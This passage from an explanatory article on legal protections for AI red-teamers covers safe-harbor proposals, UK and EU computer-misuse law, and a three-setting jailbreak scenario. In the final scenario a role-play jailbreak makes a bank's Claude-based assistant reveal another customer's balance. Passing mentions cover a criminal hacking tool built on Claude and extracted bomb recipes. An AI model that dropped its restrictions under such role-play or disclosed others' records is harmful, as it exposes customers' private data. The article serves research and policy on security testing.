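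The second part is a technical safe harbor, which protects the tester's account, because a promise not to sue doesn't stop the developer from closing it. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended. It also could not restrict research just because the findings might hurt the company.

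One objection is that criminals would claim these protections too. Trim, the forum user who built a hacking tool on Claude, could have called himself a researcher, and the developer might have hesitated to ban him. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, not on what they called themselves. Anyone who claimed it would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules. A person who sold a jailbreak on a criminal forum or kept it from the developer could not show this, so the developer could still sue.

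This is a good answer for the legal safe harbor, because a company can wait months before deciding whether to sue. It is less convincing for account bans, which are meant to stop ongoing harm. A developer that waits to find out whether a user is honest may find out too late. Longpre and colleagues recognize that researchers are difficult to tell from attackers and offer two solutions.

One proposed protection is for a university or nonprofit to vet researchers in advance, give them access through its own API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has used a similar arrangement to share social media data, with the University of Michigan as intermediary. This would work well for academics, but hobbyists such as Pliny, who doesn't use his real name, would have trouble finding anyone to vouch for them. Companies might also pick only a few friendly partners.

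The other solution is a fair appeal after a suspension, ideally with an independent reviewer. Anyone could appeal, and the company could still act at once in dangerous cases. This would have helped log4j, who got his account back only after a public outcry. But honest researchers would still lose access for a while, and a company with thousands of appeals could take months to answer them.

The paper has fairly thin evidence of how much damage the present rules do. It relies on its authors' own experience and informal conversations with colleagues, who described researchers choosing safer topics or sharing results only with friends. The paper acknowledges that this sample leaves out anyone the rules scared away completely, so it can't show how much research the rules prevented. Still, its proposed remedy would place little burden on honest companies.

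A company can protect testers by promising not to sue them, but prosecutors can still bring criminal charges, and other companies can still sue over their own systems.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British law on unauthorized access is stricter than American law. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly gain unauthorized access to any program or data on a computer. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person broke through a security measure, and the act has no defense for research in the public interest. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated to a tsunami appeal and then worried that its website was a scam. He tested the site by altering the web address, and the court fined him even though he did no damage.

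Under the British act, whether access is authorised depends on whether the owner consented to that kind of access. A developer could argue that it consents to ordinary conversation but not to jailbreaking, which its terms forbid. A defendant could answer that the terms govern how people use the chatbot, and that typing into it is the access the developer offers. No British court appears to have ruled on this, so testers in the UK have no precedent as helpful as Van Buren.

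Testers can also break the law by saving some of what a model produces. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Academic research and journalism can be reasonable excuses, but competing with friends to get a bomb recipe from a model may not be.

The EU's main computer crime law, Directive 2013/40/EU, requires member states to punish unauthorized access gained by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Under its preamble, breaking terms of service should not be enough by itself for criminal liability. A court might well consider a classifier a security measure, but a jailbreak that harms nobody would probably be a minor case. The directive sets only a minimum, so member states can be stricter.

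Britain and Portugal both moved toward protecting security researchers in December 2025. The British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a legal defense for people who find and report vulnerabilities. His announcement did not change the law, and a defense written for software vulnerabilities might not cover jailbreaks. The American policy may not cover them either. Portugal changed its cybercrime law to exempt good-faith security researchers who report what they find and don't cause harm.

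In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting approved AI developers and child-protection organizations test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. The proposal is close to what Longpre and colleagues had recommended, but it covers only government-approved organizations, so an independent tester acting alone would still be committing a crime.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers some outside evaluators protection. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided they follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The promise applies only to evaluators whom the developer has accepted through an application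 process, so it doesn't protect someone who opens an account and starts testing.

### One jailbreak in three places

If a tester finds that a certain kind of role-play gets Claude to ignore some of its restrictions, their legal position depends heavily on where they try it.

If Anthropic has admitted the tester to its bug bounty, the attack is authorized. The ban on jailbreaking doesn't apply, because it covers only people without permission, and a hacking claim would have almost no basis. The tester's main risk is breaking the bounty's own rules. Using the special access for questions outside the program would exceed that permission, and describing the jailbreak in a blog post would break the non-disclosure agreement.

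On a personal account, the same prompt violates Anthropic's policy. The company may issue a warning, slow the account down, suspend it or do nothing. A lawsuit or criminal charge is possible but very unlikely, and section 1201 probably doesn't apply. The tester can reduce these risks by stopping once the flaw is clear, reporting it promptly and keeping a record. If Anthropic closes the account, the tester should appeal rather than open another.

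Suppose a bank has built a customer service assistant on Claude and connected it to customer records. The tester logs in as an ordinary customer, uses the same role-play, and the assistant displays another customer's balance. This looks much more like hacking, because the records already existed and were off-limits to the tester in the sense that Van Buren requires.

The tester at the bank might argue that the assistant opened the records using its own valid access, and that the tester only typed a message. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* takes a related argument seriously for indirect prompt injection, where the attacker never enters the system. But the tester's message also closely resembles SQL injection, an older attack that the paper discusses. In SQL injection, someone types database commands, rather than plain English, into an ordinary form such as a search box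 to make a website reveal its data. The legal scholar Orin Kerr considers this illegal because it is contrary to the form's intended function.

Permission from Anthropic would not help, because the records belong to the bank. HackerOne's safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so the bank would have to adopt it too. Good intentions might persuade a federal prosecutor to drop the case, but the bank could still sue. The customer whose balance appeared on the screen might also have a claim.

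Under the rules that Longpre and colleagues propose, a tester who comes across someone else's data should stop immediately, report it and delete every copy. Someone testing a bank's assistant would be safer getting the bank's written permission first, then using two of their own accounts and trying to make the assistant reveal one account's balance to the other.
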